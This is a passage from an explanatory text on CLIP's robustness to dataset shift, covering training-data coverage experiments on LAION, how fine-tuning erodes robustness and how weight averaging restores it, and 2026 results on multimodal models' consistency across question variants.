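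Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps indirectly, because collecting captioned pictures is much easier than labelling a varied set by hand. The evidence that captions don't directly improve robustness is good at the scale of these experiments. But the models trained on the Flickr pictures got at most 38% of ImageNet right, so applying the conclusion to a model at 76% is an extrapolation. The experiments also don't show which property of the distribution matters. A more varied training set may help the network learn features that work anywhere, or it may simply already contain sketches.

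### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second possibility on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. LAION does resemble the test sets. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate among LAION's 400 million images, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates and 35% of those without a close counterpart.

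They therefore built a training set that is no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is:

1. Remove duplicates from LAION, leaving about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar ImageNet training picture. Similarity here is the cosine between the feature vectors of a CLIP model.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that picture is.
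4. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

They repeated this for each of the other test sets and once for all of them together.

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

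The earlier worked example used the model in the second row. With the look-alikes, its effective robustness on sketches would be about 36 points, so removing them lowered it by about 5 points. Accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

This rules out near-copies as the main explanation. But the procedure deletes only drawings that are close to a test drawing, such as two similar drawings of a dog, and keeps thousands of others from which a network can learn how drawings represent objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether a model could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog.

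In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, an overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed the whole style from the training data. They split LAION into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, and trained CLIP on photographs only. For comparison, they trained it on equally many random LAION images, of which they estimate 8% to 14% are renditions. Training without renditions substantially lowered accuracy on them at every training size, and replacing some photographs with renditions raised it again. The two results are compatible, because CLIP doesn't need to have seen something very close to a test sketch, but much of its advantage depends on having seen sketches.

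Zero-shot CLIP does less well on handwritten digits, which are largely outside that coverage. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that it recognises only 88% of the digits in MNIST, compared with 99.75% for people. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for similar images and found almost none. They also note that a linear classifier trained on MNIST's raw pixels and labels does better.

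### Coverage without invariance

The 2015 claim concerns what a network can do about the distance between a fixed source domain and the target, whereas training on web images changes the source. Suppose that 10% of the training images are renditions, distributed like the renditions in the target, and the rest are photographs. Then no image is more than ten times as likely in the target as in the source. By the bound for overlapping domains, the target risk is at most ten times the source risk, so a classifier with a source risk of 0.02 has a target risk of at most 0.20. If the source contains only photographs, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. CLIP trains on captions rather than class labels, so the calculation illustrates the effect of coverage but does not give a guarantee for CLIP.

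This change barely reduces domain discrepancy. The total variation distance between such a source and the target can be as high as 0.9, compared with 1 when the source has no renditions, and the proxy A-distance can still reach 1.8 out of 2. CLIP's features are consistent with this, since DomainNet's styles can still be identified from them almost without error. Training a network to match both paintings and photographs to their captions encourages it to place a painted dog where the last layer will recognise it, but not to remove the information that the image is a painting.

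CLIP is therefore weak evidence that depth narrows the gap. The ResNet-101 that loses 51 points on sketches is also deep, and CLIP differs from it mainly in its training data. Researchers still dispute how much of CLIP's remaining robustness comes from features that would work in a style absent from training, and the 2024 experiments suggest that the share is smaller than the original comparison implied.

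### What fine-tuning does to the advantage

The new last layer in the CLIP table raised ImageNet accuracy by 9 points and lowered accuracy on four of the five variants. OpenAI compares models trained on ImageNet to a student who prepares with past exam papers. This is a conjecture about ImageNet models in general, but the table supports it for the last layer. Both columns use the same features, so the loss on sketches and renditions comes entirely from last-layer weights that suit ImageNet's photographs.

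Training all the layers does more damage. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) gives these figures for a smaller CLIP model before and after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 64.0% |
| ObjectNet | 54.0% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% |
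| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 35.2% |

Accuracy rose on the set that most resembles ImageNet and fell on the other four. Effective robustness fell further than accuracy, because a model with 80.7% accuracy on ImageNet should do better on every variant than one with 68.3%. The mid-sized DataComp model's average accuracy dropped from 76% to 71%. The earlier single-feature example shows how training on a narrow source can cause such losses.

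Fine-tuning CLIP on a narrow dataset reduces its robustness much more than fine-tuning on a broader one. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on downstream datasets, including variants of ImageNet, and tested them on other dataset shifts.

| Data behind the CLIP model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
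| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 50.2% | 19.0% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 53.5% | 16.1% |

The model with the most pretraining data started highest and ended lowest. Some of the collapse occurs because a set such as ImageNet-A covers only 200 classes, while ImageNet-Sketch covers 1,000.

The loss is partly reversible. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the weights of the two networks. If $\theta_0$ stands for the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

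$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. On the five variants this model was more accurate on average than either of the two it came from, and it kept or improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet. Getting better at ImageNet's photographs therefore doesn't require giving up the rest, but ordinary fine-tuning gives it up anyway.

### Large multimodal models in 2026

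The leading models of 2026 answer questions about pictures in words, and researchers test them on shifts other than the ImageNet variants. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 visual tasks, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and working out how a shape folds. Each task has in-distribution and out-of-distribution question sets.

| Model | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
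| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71.3% | 48.7% |

The best model's error rate is more than two and a half times as high on the second set as on the first. However, these models were tested without any training on the benchmark, so the labels for the two sets describe how the benchmark is divided, not what the models were trained on. Some of the drop in accuracy may only mean that the second set is harder.

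In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller changes. They wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants of each, with different names, order or layout but the same logic. Eighteen models answered each question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model answers a question and all three of its variants correctly on four out of four tries each. On this stricter score, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

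The stricter score mixes two kinds of failure. One is inconsistency on an unchanged input. Suppose a model is always right on three questions of a family and right five times out of six on the fourth. Its single-try accuracy on the family is 96%, but if four of its six answers to the fourth question are picked at random, the chance that all four are correct is one in three, so the family scores 33%. The other kind is sensitivity to changes in the input, which is the part that bears on dataset shift. A model that is always right on three questions and always wrong on the fourth gets a family score of 0 for this reason. Averaged over the models, each kind accounts for about half of the shortfall.

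The sensitivity doesn't seem to come from a missing skill. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others, and among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question. Different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

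The original questions were about as hard for the models as the variants, so this isn't a drop from a familiar domain to an unfamiliar one. The questions are also a biased sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. They aren't trivial for people either. A single person working with pen and paper correctly answered 91% of the original questions in the final set, which is below the best models' accuracy on one try.

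The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on families of text questions and between 64% and 89% on families with images, and 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. More reasoning also helped much less on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at low effort instead of high, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones, perhaps because the image features lack detail that the questions need and that reasoning cannot supply. Kelly and colleagues did not examine the features, so the models may instead have the detail and fail to use it.
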